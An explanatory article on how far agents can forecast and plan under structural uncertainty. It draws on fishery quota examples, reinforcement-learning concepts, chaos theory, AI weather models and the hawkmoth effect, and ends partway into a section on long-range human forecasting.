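# How Far Agents Can Plan and Predict Under Structural Uncertainty

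## What are a predictable horizon and structural uncertainty?

People, organisations and computer programs that plan ahead choose between actions by forecasting what each would lead to. Forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they go, and the *predictable horizon* is the point beyond which a forecast is no better than a simple baseline such as the long-run average. *Structural uncertainty* means not knowing the right form of the model behind the forecast, including which variables and causal links belong in it. This affects the predictable horizon because a model with a missing variable can be accurate for a few steps and then badly wrong.

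Suppose a manager sets a yearly quota on the tonnage of striped bass that boats may land. Each spring a survey estimates the stock, and a formula fitted to twenty years of records predicts next year's stock from this year's stock and the catch. The formula leaves out herring, which bass eat. When herring become scarce, the bass decline a year or two later, almost regardless of the quota. Nobody counts the herring and the manager has never thought about them, so a decline looks like bad luck or overfishing. During a run of good herring years, the formula forecasts very well.

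The case is a simpler variant of a simulation in *The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022), which has five species: bass, cormorants, and three kinds of herring that both eat. The manager in that simulation counts only the bass and cormorants but does know that herring exist.

### The quota as a decision problem

Reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which agents learn from rewards, has standard terms for problems like this, and ecologists use much the same ones. The *state* is the condition of the system when the agent must decide, here the tonnage of bass in the sea. The *action* is what the agent chooses, here the quota. The *transition* is the rule that leads from one state to the next. Since chance usually plays a part, the rule is written as P(s′ | s, a), the probability of the next state s′ given the present state s and the action a. The *reward* is a number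 for how well a step went, such as the year's profit. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state, such as landing a fifth of whatever the survey finds. An agent's *world model* is its representation of the transitions, which for the manager is the formula.

These parts make up a *Markov decision process* if the next state and the reward depend on nothing earlier than the present state and action. Whether this condition holds depends a good deal on what the state includes. Suppose that the survey finds 10,000 tonnes of bass in two different years, and that the manager allows a catch of 2,000 tonnes both times. In one year herring are plentiful and the stock grows to 10,500 tonnes; in the other they are scarce and it falls to 8,000. If the state includes only the tonnage of bass, the condition fails, because older surveys would help predict the next state: a stock that has been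 shrinking hints at scarce herring. Adding herring to the state can make the condition hold again. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that one can always use the entire history as the state, though such a state may be far too large to work with.

A manager who knows about herring but can't count them faces *partial observability*. The agent has to act on observations that give incomplete or noisy information about the system's state. It usually does this by keeping a *belief state*, a probability distribution over the system's possible states, and revising it after each observation. Measurement error is enough to make a problem partially observed, even with no hidden species. *Resolving the measurement uncertainty paradox in ecological management* (2018) treats quota-setting as a Markov decision process that becomes partially observed when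 the survey measures the stock with error.

Ignoring observation error can do serious harm. Williams and Brown (2023), in *Four conservation challenges and a synthesis*, cite the collapse of the Argentine hake fishery, where harvest rules that assumed perfect surveys led to a misjudged population and severe overfishing. Accounting for the error exactly means calculating the belief state and the best policy, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls wildly intractable, so people approximate.

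A belief state also includes only the possibilities an agent has considered. A manager who suspects that herring are a factor can put a 30% probability on "herring are scarce this year", but calculating more accurately won't add that possibility to the belief state of a manager who has never thought of herring.

### The discount factor

This year's quota affects the stock for decades, so the agent needs some way to add up rewards that arrive at different times. The usual way is a *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step reduces the weight of a reward. The total is then

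r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now and r₁ the reward one step later. With γ = 0.9 the weights run 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on, and if they go on for ever they add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. One unit of profit every year for ever is therefore worth as much to this agent as ten years of undiscounted profit, which is the sense in which γ = 0.9 gives a horizon of about 10 steps. With γ = 0.99 the weights add up to 100, and the horizon is about 100 steps.

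Murphy gives another interpretation, in which everything ends at the next step with probability 1 − γ. An agent with γ = 0.9 plans as if the fishery had a one in ten chance of closing for good each year, which means it would close after ten years on average.

The horizon 1/(1 − γ) is only a rough figure, because discounting fades rewards out gradually:

| Discount factor | Rough horizon | Weight of a reward 10 steps away | 50 steps away | 100 steps away |
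|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.00003 |
| γ = 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 |

In both rows, a bit more than a third of the total weight lies beyond the nominal horizon. The horizon is counted in steps, so its length in time depends on how long each step lasts. A manager who sets quotas monthly with γ = 0.9 looks about ten months ahead. In Murphy's example, an agent that acts every tenth of a second with γ = 0.95 looks two seconds ahead.

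### Skill and the three horizons

To say that a forecast has stopped being any good, one needs something to compare it with. A *baseline forecast* is a forecast made without a detailed model, such as the long-run average or "no change from this year". *Skill* is the improvement over the baseline, and a common way to score it is

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of the baseline).

A perfect forecast scores 1, one as accurate as the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Suppose the long-run average misses the true stock by 1,000 tonnes in a typical year, while the manager's formula misses by 300 tonnes one year ahead, 600 at two years, 900 at three and 1,100 at four. The formula's skill is then 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.1. Its predictable horizon is three years, and from the fourth year on the manager would do better to use the average.

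The predictable horizon depends on the baseline. A forecast of "no change" is often hard to beat one year ahead and easy to beat ten years ahead, so a forecaster who picks the weaker baseline at each distance overstates the horizon. How far ahead a forecast is useful also depends on the user's needs. Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues (2015), in *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants*, define a forecast horizon as the distance at which forecast quality falls below a chosen threshold. The predictable horizon is the special case in which that threshold is zero skill. If the manager needs to be within 500 tonnes, the useful horizon is one year. Petchey and colleagues also separate *intrinsic* predictability, which the best possible model would achieve, from the *realised* predictability of the model someone has. The manager's three-year horizon reflects realised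 predictability, and a formula that included herring might extend it.

The *planning horizon* is how far ahead the agent looks when it chooses an action, often set by a discount factor. The *evaluation horizon* is how far ahead results count when somebody judges the agent's performance. Unlike the predictable horizon, neither is defined by accuracy. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) treat the evaluation horizon as fixed by the problem and the planning horizon as a setting the planner can change, so the two need not match.

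The manager's three horizons can easily differ. Suppose the legal test is the state of the stock in thirty years, the manager plans with γ = 0.9, and the formula's forecasts have skill for three years. The manager then gives results in year five 0.59 of full weight, although the formula's forecast for that year is worse than the long-run average. Results in year thirty, which decide the legal test, get only 0.04. The manager can freely choose only the planning horizon, and a longer one isn't obviously better. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2024) finds that a shorter one may help when the agent sees only part of the state.

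Forecasting skill also doesn't guarantee good decisions. Boettiger compared two simplified models in the five-species simulation. Model A treats the three herring species as one and forecasts bass and cormorants accurately. Model B omits the feeding link between bass and herring, and its forecasts are much worse. Yet managing the system with Model B achieved nearly the best attainable result (a weighted mix of cormorant conservation and harvest value), while managing it with Model A achieved only 38% of that result and caused a decline that Model A correctly predicted.

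### Four kinds of ignorance

The manager's forecasts can miss for four reasons, and more data helps with some of them much more than with others.

*Chance* is the variation that would remain even if the model and its numbers were right. For example, a storm in spawning season kills the young fish one year and not the next. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2020) notes that more observations reduce the uncertainty that comes from limited data but never reduce chance. Fifty years of records can show how often such storms come, but not whether one will come next spring.

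*Parameter uncertainty* means not knowing the right numbers to use in a model whose form is correct. For example, we may not know whether the bass grow by 20% or 30% a year when food is plentiful. This kind of uncertainty is the easiest to handle, and ordinary data collection reduces it.

Structural uncertainty is doubt about the form of a model. In the easier case, the agent can list the candidate forms. For models that join climate and economy, *Feedback, Dynamics, and Optimal Control in Climate Economics* (2018) likewise distinguishes between parametric uncertainty about values and structural uncertainty about the functional form of the equations. Its example is a feedback loop that the climate-economy model DICE left out, in which warming thaws permafrost, which releases methane and causes more warming. The direction of causation can also be uncertain. *Incorporating structural uncertainty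 in causal decision making* (2025) studies an agent that doesn't know whether X causes Y or Y causes X. Both structures may fit the same records, but changing X will change Y only if X causes Y.

Data can reduce this kind of uncertainty too. In the method that Williams and Brown describe, the agent gives each candidate model a weight, multiplies the weight each year by the probability the model had assigned to what then happened, and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. Suppose that the manager has two candidates, one with herring and one without, and gives each a weight of 0.5. The stock drops sharply. The bass-only model had given such a drop a probability of 0.1 and the herring model 0.4, so the products are 0.05 and 0.20, and the new weights are 0.2 and 0.8. The method does need data on which the candidates disagree. If herring were plentiful throughout the records, both models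 may fit them equally well and the weights will hardly move. (Williams and Brown use "structural uncertainty" for unknown parameter values as well, since the updating works the same way. The narrower sense is more useful here, because no choice of growth rate will turn a bass-only formula into one with herring in it.)

*Unawareness* is the position of the manager at the start, who has never thought of the variable that matters and so gives it no probability. Formal models of this condition exist, but the arithmetic just given already shows the basic problem. The weights always sum to 1 across the models on the list, so if every model includes only bass, a surprising year moves weight among those models and never to one that includes herring.

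A second simulation by Boettiger shows how badly this can go. It has a single fish stock, a yearly quota and two candidate models, both false. Model 1 forecasts poorly but correctly locates the stock size at which the fish grow fastest, and in a case this simple the best quota depends almost entirely on that size. Model 2 follows the true growth curve more closely overall but gets that size wrong, which leads to overfishing. The simulated manager began with 99% belief in Model 1. One round of updating moved almost all of that belief to Model 2, and afterwards both the catch and the stock stayed lower than if the manager had learned nothing. The manager had no sign that anything was wrong, because Model 2's forecasts kept coming true. Widening the list to 42 candidate models helped only a little.

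That simulation is an imperfect stand-in for unawareness because the candidates lack a curve rather than an unimagined species, and Boettiger grants that a flexible enough set of candidates would have solved the problem given enough data. But the failure has the same source, which is that the true model is not among the candidates. More data of the same sort can at best raise a suspicion, when errors keep turning out larger than chance should allow, and somebody still has to think of the herring. Boettiger suggests one way to prompt that thought, which is to try something none of the models recommends, such as an experimental cut in the quota, and so push the stock to sizes where the favoured model's errors become plain.

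### Agents that choose by consequences

This matters most to an agent that relies on forecasts to act. A *consequentialist agent* chooses acts by comparing the outcomes it expects from them. The term describes how an agent chooses, without implying consequentialism, the moral theory that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. A manager who chooses between quotas by comparing the bribes each would bring in is a consequentialist agent. The textbook reinforcement learning agent is also one, since its goal is the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Murphy describes that goal as an instance of the principle of maximum expected utility.

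An agent can also choose without forecasting. Boettiger mentions a rule for quotas that raises the harvest slightly if the stock has gone up and otherwise lowers it slightly. The rule isn't optimal, but it works across a wide range of growth curves, provided they have a single peak. A manager who simply follows it is not a consequentialist agent in this sense, even if the ministry adopted the rule because of its good results.

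Some learning programs fall near the border between methods that forecast and methods that don't. DQN, a well-known algorithm that learned to play Atari games, learns to estimate the total future reward for each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Boettiger groups it with the methods that do without forecasts, which is fair in that it never predicts the next state of the world. But it does compare expected results, and its estimates are forecasts of reward. If it learned them from bass counts in years when herring were plentiful, they are wrong in much the same way as the manager's formula.

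## How soon do forecasts fail, with a right model and with a wrong one?

The bass manager's forecasts failed because the formula left out herring. Forecasts can also fail when the equations are exactly right, sometimes within days, because nobody can measure a system's current state perfectly.

A small error in the starting state often does little harm. A clock that starts ten seconds slow is still about ten seconds slow a month later. But in a *chaotic* system, such as the weather, a small error grows exponentially, multiplying by roughly the same factor in every period of equal length.

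### The horizon of a right model

Let δ be the error in the starting measurement, Δ the largest error the user can tolerate, and λ the growth rate, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent. After a time t the error is about δ × e^(λt), where e is 2.718. The forecast fails at the time T when this reaches Δ:

δ × e^(λT) = Δ, so T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

This is an approximation because λ averages over conditions in which errors grow at different rates, and because the growth tails off once the error is as large as the system's ordinary variation. If the user sets Δ to the typical error of using the long-run average as a forecast, T is roughly the predictable horizon.

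Because the horizon grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, even large improvements in precision extend it only modestly. Measuring 1,000 times more precisely adds ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 to the logarithm, and so adds 6.9/λ to the horizon, however long it was before. If errors double every day, λ is 0.69 per day and the gain is ten days. Gaining another ten days requires another thousandfold improvement, or a millionfold in total. Heninger and Johnson (2023) call these logarithmic returns in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*.

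### Twelve bounces of a pinball

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, works through the arithmetic for a simplified game of pinball. Three disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gaps L between them are 5 cm wide. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

Suppose two launches differ sideways by a tiny distance d. The balls strike the first disk at slightly different points, where its round surface faces directions that differ by at least d/R radians. Each ball bounces off at the same angle at which it came in, so the two paths now diverge by at least twice that, 2d/R. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2Ld/R apart. With these measurements 2L/R is 5, so every bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

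An error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, over 12 bounces and reaches 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits a disk dead centre, the other misses it. The formula gives the same answer, since λ is ln 5 ≈ 1.6 per bounce and T is 11.9 bounces. With a launcher accurate to a tenth of a micrometre, a thousand times the width of an atom, T would already be 7.6 bounces.

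Twelve is a high estimate, because the calculation assumes that the player sets the ball's velocity perfectly, and because glancing hits spread the paths by more than a factor of five. Aiming more finely than an atom's width wouldn't help, since Heisenberg's uncertainty principle then makes the velocity less certain.

### When better measurement stops helping

In the formula, T grows slowly but without limit as δ shrinks towards zero. The pinball player hits a limit only because quantum mechanics stops δ from shrinking indefinitely. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz described a harsher possibility, in which the horizon stays finite however small the starting error is.

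Air moves at many scales, from gusts to weather systems thousands of kilometres wide, and the smaller motions change faster. An error in the gusts soon spoils the forecast of the clouds around them, then of the storms, then of the large systems. Reducing the starting error therefore confines it to smaller scales, where it grows faster (λ is larger).

An example with invented numbers shows why this puts a ceiling on T. Suppose an error takes 5 days to spread from features 500 km wide to the continental weather map, 3 days to spread from 250 km to 500 km, 1.8 days from 125 km to 250 km, and so on, with each stage taking 0.6 times as long as the one at the next larger scale. Instruments that resolve finer detail add more stages, but these are shorter and shorter, so the total can never exceed 5 + 3 + 1.8 + 1.08 + … = 5/(1 − 0.6) = 12.5 days. Meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect,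 to distinguish it from ordinary chaos with a constant λ.

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts to Jule Charney and colleagues, who in 1966 found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere and extrapolated from there. Lorenz later acknowledged that his 1969 model left out important atmospheric processes. Researchers have since run more detailed physics-based models twice from almost identical starts to see how long the two runs stay alike. The differences between the runs levelled off after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

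### AI weather models and the two-week limit

Neural networks have reopened the question of how soon forecasts fail. AI weather models learn from about forty years of *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather that blends observations with a physics-based model. Given the present weather, an AI model predicts the weather some hours later, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next one. On common measures, these models match or beat the best physics-based models for forecasts up to ten days ahead.

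Vonich and Hakim tested how well Google DeepMind's weather model GraphCast could forecast from the best possible starting state. They used 732 starting times, two a day through 2020, a year outside GraphCast's training data. From each, they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this hundreds of times. The final adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in measuring the atmosphere.

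Ten days ahead, the adjusted starts cut the mean squared error by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. In a subset of 61 cases, Vonich and Hakim adjusted the start to fit 32 days. In those cases, the forecasts had statistically significant skill for 33 days. The correlation between forecast and actual departures from normal stayed at or above 0.6, the usual standard for a useful forecast, for 27.5 days.

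This method cannot forecast next month's weather, because finding the right initial conditions requires already knowing that weather. Vonich and Hakim present the result as proof that such initial conditions exist. They reason that if errors at the smallest scales overwhelmed the large scales within two weeks, no initial conditions should let a model track the real atmosphere for a month.

One objection is that GraphCast may be missing the process that sets the limit. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2023 test in which Tobias Selz and George Craig made tiny changes to the starting state of another AI weather model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather. In physics-based models, such small errors grow rapidly at first, but in Pangu-Weather they did not. In 2026 Selz and Craig found the same lack of rapid early growth in AI models of different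 designs. Vonich and Hakim confirmed that GraphCast lacks it too. They reply that the forecasts matched real weather rather than a second run of the same model, so perhaps small-scale errors affect the large scales only weakly and the absence of that growth from the AI models is realistic.

Newer models that generate sets of possible forecasts seem to have a similar problem. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, ran four of them for five days from a single date in June 2021. The forecasts spread apart realistically at large scales. At small scales the models reproduced the fast initial growth poorly, but the evidence for this is limited. At a scale of about 400 km, three of the four began with forecasts already as far apart as they would get, so the test was informative mainly for the fourth, NeuralGCM-ENS, which did fail to reproduce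 the growth.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both the missing growth and the good forecasts. They experimented with a standard toy atmosphere that has 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks that learned only from the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks of the same design that learned from all the variables at short intervals did show something like it, and forecast the slow variables about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather behaves similarly. The version that steps forward a day at a time has useful skill for 9.3 days. The version that steps an hour at a time shows much faster growth of small errors, and its useful skill lasts 2.0 days. (Some of that loss may have a duller cause, because an hourly model takes 24 times as many steps and every step adds some error.)

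On this account, a network that sees only coarse data learns the average effect of small, fast motions on large ones without tracking the small motions, so errors in the small motions don't affect its forecasts. Leaving out gusts helps the weather networks because the effects of gusts largely average out, but the bass manager lost accuracy by leaving out herring, whose good and bad spells last for years.

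The thirty-day claim has since weakened, in large part because of Vonich and Hakim's own later work. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they took 36 dates from 2017 and adjusted a small part of GraphCast instead of the starting state, again with hindsight and separately for each date. Over ten days, this reduced the forecast error by 76%, compared with 79% from adjusting the starting state, so a better fit to past weather doesn't show which of the two caused the error. When they then accepted only changes to the starting state that also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast, the improvement GraphCast got from the starting state alone fell from 79% to 31%. Much of the original gain may therefore have come from starting states that cancelled GraphCast's own errors. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that the earlier result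 shows a longer predictability limit for the atmosphere itself.

The real limit on forecasts could still be well above two weeks, but a month of agreement found with hindsight is weak evidence for that. Forecasts made from today's measurements still stop being useful after roughly ten days.

### What stays predictable

Chaos limits forecasts of some quantities but not others. The pinball's position can't be predicted beyond a dozen bounces, but on a frictionless board the ball's speed never changes, so a forecast of the speed is as accurate after a thousand bounces as after one. Physicists call a quantity that stays constant in this way *conserved*.

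Averages often survive too. Take a pond in which the fish population, as a share of the most the pond can hold, follows the rule

next week's share = 4 × share × (1 − share).

Ecologists know this as the logistic map. It is chaotic, and errors double every week on average. Someone who measures the stock to within one part in a thousand cannot predict whether the pond will be full or nearly empty ten weeks or so later. But the rule also implies that over many years the pond will average half full, and that it will be less than a tenth full in about 20% of weeks. Long-run figures like these can serve as the baseline forecast.

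Heninger and Johnson point out two exceptions. In some systems the long-run statistics drift unpredictably, and in others they depend on how the system started. In either case, an average over past years is also a poor guide.

Slow variables also extend how far ahead forecasters can predict. Ocean temperatures change over months, so forecasters keep some skill long after they can no longer predict the weather in detail. People who have to act in a chaotic system can also keep it in states that are easier to predict. AI Impacts observes that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it up a ramp that returns it to the flippers, and keep it away from the places where it bounces wildly. A later section covers how much this helps a very capable AI system.

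### A slightly wrong equation

In the theory so far, the forecaster has had the right equations. Even if the system is chaotic, the forecaster can then start from a cloud of possible states instead of a single one, run the equations on every point in the cloud, and report the share of points that end up in each place as its probability. The cloud spreads as the forecast reaches further ahead, but the probabilities stay as good as the starting information allows.

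Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argue that this remedy fails if the equation has even a slightly wrong form. In their example, a demon's two apprentices forecast the fish stock in a pond, and both measure the current stock imperfectly. The Senior Apprentice knows the true equation, while the Freshman uses the logistic map, which is not quite right. The true equation is a weighted average of the logistic map (90%) and a slightly different curve (10%). For any given stock, the two equations' predictions for the following week differ by at most 0.005, or half a percent of what the pond can hold.

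The table starts both rules from exactly the same pond, 30% full:

| Week | Freshman's equation | True equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0% full | 83.7% full |
| 2 | 53.8% | 54.0% |
| 4 | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| 6 | 32.1% | 34.6% |
| 8 | 44.8% | 34.5% |
| 10 | 4.3% | 34.7% |

In week ten the Freshman expects a nearly empty pond but finds it a third full. Both rules started from the same state, so perfect measurement would not have helped.

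The horizon formula explains the timing fairly well. A wrong equation acts like a new measurement error every week, here of up to 0.005. If it doubles weekly, an error of that size takes ln(1/0.005)/ln 2 ≈ 7.6 weeks to grow to 1, the full scale of the pond. Surveying the fish more accurately can't extend this time, because the error comes from the equation. Weather forecasters face the same limit. According to Vonich and Hakim, David Orrell and colleagues showed in 2001 that small changes to the starting state can offset a model's errors only for a limited time.

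The Freshman's probabilities fail as well. Frigg and colleagues started 1,024 points close to the true state, ran them under both rules, and counted how many landed in each of 32 equal slices of the range from empty to full. The two sets of counts were similar after two and four weeks but barely overlapped after eight weeks, so the Freshman was confident of outcomes that weren't going to happen. The forecasts often failed from other starting states too. In 2,048 repeats from random starts, the two forecasts for week eight agreed in only about a quarter of cases, and in almost half they were about as far apart as in the original example.

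The Freshman's probabilities still look good four weeks ahead, so in the story the Freshman opens a casino. Customers bet on which slice the stock will be in after four weeks, and the casino sets its odds from the Freshman's forecast. An outcome with a forecast probability of 1% pays £100 for a £1 stake. Nine customers start with £1,000 each. They know nothing the casino doesn't, and each follows a mechanical rule, such as always staking a tenth of their money on outcomes that the casino rates between 1/16 and 1/8. After 2,500 rounds, seven of them have at least ten times their starting money and the other two are broke. When Frigg and colleagues gave the casino £1,000,000 and ran it from 2,048 different starting points, most of the casinos went bust within a few rounds and none lasted beyond 40.

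Customers who know nothing special can win so much because mistakes in the odds don't cancel. If the true probability of an outcome the house rates at 1% is 3%, a £1 bet on it returns £3 on average. If the true probability is zero, the customer loses only £1. The house therefore pays heavily for outcomes it has underrated and collects only small stakes on those it has overrated. Frigg and colleagues compare the house to insurers and policy makers who set premiums or policies from an imperfect model.

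### Is the pond typical?

This problem is called the *hawkmoth effect*, by analogy with the butterfly effect. The example is sound, and its critics mostly dispute how far it generalises.

Frigg and colleagues base their general argument on *structural stability*. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if a small change to its equations changes its trajectories only a little. Nearly all smoothly flowing systems in two dimensions have this property, but two-dimensional systems of this kind can't be chaotic. Stephen Smale proved in 1966 that in higher dimensions some systems have no structurally stable system near them. Frigg and colleagues conclude that people should assume a nonlinear model is structurally unstable until somebody argues otherwise, and that whoever wants to predict with the model has to make that argument. They concede that they know of no rigorous proof that forecasts from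 slightly different equations diverge in general.

Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, take the presumptive targets to include some of the models that climate scientists use. In a companion paper, *Missing the Forest for the Fish* (2016), they treat the case as an argument by analogy from the pond to those models, and look for differences that weaken it. One difference is that the Freshman tries to forecast the stock in a particular week, whereas climate projections usually concern averages over decades. Averages remain reliable in the pond. By weeks 16 and 32 the Freshman's probabilities have drifted back towards the true ones, because both are settling into similar long-run patterns. Frigg and colleagues report this themselves, but answer that we can't assume similar equations will have similar long-run patterns.

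In *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017) accept that model error sometimes seems to ruin forecasts faster than ordinary chaos does, but they deny that anyone has shown this to be normal. They also deny that a lack of structural stability would show it. A frictionless pendulum illustrates why. It is structurally unstable, because even the faintest friction would gradually bring it to rest. Yet a forecaster who ignores very faint friction will predict the pendulum well for hundreds of swings. Structural instability means that some small change would alter the long-run pattern, but it does not determine how soon the difference would be noticeable.

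Structural stability wouldn't help the Freshman either. It would guarantee that some trajectory of the wrong model stays close to the true one, but that trajectory generally starts from a slightly different state, and the Freshman can't know which. Vonich and Hakim in effect searched for such a state in GraphCast, but they needed to know the weather they were forecasting to find it.

Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, maintain that these criticisms fail. But they claim only that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, errors in its form limit the probability forecasts it can give. This leaves open the critics' question of how often large errors follow.

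Bschir and Braunack-Mayer (2018), in *Predicting under Structural Uncertainty*, argue that Frigg and colleagues underrate the statistical tools for handling doubt about a model, though they concede that model error is a serious worry for climate models. A simple tool would help even in the pond example. If the Freshman suspects that the equation is off by about 0.005 a week, adding random noise of that size to every point each week makes the cloud spread. By week eight the forecast would be close to the long-run average, which is uninformative, but a casino relying on it wouldn't go bankrupt. Weather services do something similar when they vary uncertain parts of the model, as well as the starting state, across a set of forecasts.

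The noise has to be about the right size, and choosing it requires some idea of how wrong the model is. Without the noise, better measurement can make the cloud more likely to miss the truth. In the pond, measurement error and model error both double every week, so their ratio stays about the same. A survey that is off by much more than 0.005 gives a cloud wide enough to cover the truth, while a very precise survey gives a narrow cloud that misses it.

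A narrower version of Frigg and colleagues' original claim still holds, and it is important. A model can be nearly right at each step and still give confident, badly wrong probabilities several steps later, without any sign of the error in its output. How soon this happens depends on the system. All weather models are wrong in some respect, but the good ones still predict better than the long-run average for more than a week. Forecasters know this because they can check a new forecast against the weather every day. Users of a model whose forecasts take decades to check have much less reason for confidence. Models that agents learn from data raise the same issue, which the section on planning with learned models discusses.

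### Can an agent work out its own horizon?

*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) argues that an agent cannot always work out in advance when its forecasts will fail. The paper defines an agent's horizon as the longest time for which its predictions stay within a fixed tolerance from every possible starting state. Its central proposition is that a consistent reasoning system cannot compute this horizon for arbitrary chaotic environments, even deterministic ones.

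Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will halt. Ganguly argues that an agent checking its predictions at all future times faces the same difficulty, because it can't know when to stop simulating. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system capable of arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Ganguly also argues that an agent whose model of the world includes itself would run into this limit when it tried to verify its forecasts.

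Ganguly offers only a proof sketch, and it has gaps. Turing's result applies to searches that might go on for ever, but under Ganguly's own version of the horizon formula, prediction in a chaotic system must fail by a certain time. An agent that knows the formula's constants can stop searching at that point. As for Gödel, the sketch doesn't show that a statement such as "these forecasts hold for ten days" is equivalent to a statement of the agent's own consistency. Some theorem of this kind may well be true, since mathematicians have shown how to embed a general-purpose computer in a simple dynamical system, which makes some questions about the system undecidable. But a proof that no method works for every environment would still allow methods that work for particular ones, just as programmers routinely prove that particular programs halt.

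The pond example suggests a simpler obstacle that doesn't depend on a theorem about computation. If the Freshman runs the model to find the forecast horizon, the cloud of points stays tight for several weeks and the forecasts look excellent. The check can't expose the error because it uses the same wrong equation as the forecast. An AI weather model without the butterfly effect would mislead users in a similar way if they took its error growth at face value. It implies that forecasts could keep getting longer as measurements improve, whether or not this is true of the real atmosphere.

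Weather services estimate their forecast horizons by scoring past forecasts against what happened. A figure such as Pangu-Weather's 9.3 days is therefore an estimate, not a proof, and it holds only while the weather behaves as it did in the years scored. The method also needs many outcomes. A weather service can score hundreds of ten-day forecasts in a year, but a manager who makes a thirty-year forecast of the bass stock has to wait thirty years to score it.

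## How far ahead do people and AI systems forecast well?

Much like the bass manager, people who forecast politics, the economy or technology have no equations that are even nearly right, and the outcomes that would test their forecasts can take decades to arrive.

Most researchers who score such forecasts use the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome does best by reporting their real belief.

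### Experts, one to five years ahead

The best-known record comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected political and economic forecasts from specialists in the late 20th century and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Each specialist answered about seventeen forecasting questions about each of four countries, two inside their field and two outside it. The questions included whether the majority party in a country's legislature would keep its majority two elections later, and whether economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over five years.

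*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, breaks down Tetlock's scores by how far ahead people were forecasting. Specialists in their own field predicted about 16% of the variation in outcomes one or two years ahead, and about 13% at longer ranges, mostly three to five years. For people forecasting outside their field, the figure fell from 14% to 13%. Tetlock later wrote, correctly, that accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", but Muehlhauser points out that the decline was smaller than this phrase suggests.

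The specialists were not very accurate to begin with. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) recall that the specialists had trouble beating simple base rates (how often such things usually happen) on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Judged against base rates, the specialists could forecast these only a very short way ahead, if at all. Tetlock and colleagues also note that the 2005 study had no data bearing directly on whether forecasting beyond five years is futile, though people sometimes cite it as proof that it is.

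### Tournaments, up to about a year ahead

From 2011 to 2015, Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran the Good Judgment Project, whose thousands of volunteers forecast world events in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The volunteers with the best records became known as *superforecasters*. Most of the forecasts looked one to six months ahead.

Muehlhauser reproduces an unpublished chart from the project, showing how forecasters' accuracy varied with the time left before a question closed. The chart uses AUC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary volunteers did about as well as guessing. Superforecasters did much better, scoring about the same as they did 125 days before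 closing. According to the Hindustan Times's *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), Mellers and colleagues reported in 2015 that superforecasters could tell what would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

So the ordinary volunteers' horizon of about a year reflected their skill more than any limit on how predictable the events were. The superforecasters' horizon is unknown because they were still accurate on the longest-range questions. Muehlhauser thinks the chart is at least compatible with a slow decline in accuracy over longer periods.

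### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

A small side project of Tetlock's original study collected longer-range forecasts, and those for 25 years ahead could all be scored by 2022. Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the probability that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also made forecasts about 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock and colleagues classed forecasters as specialists if they had worked on the topic professionally, and the others as well-educated generalists.

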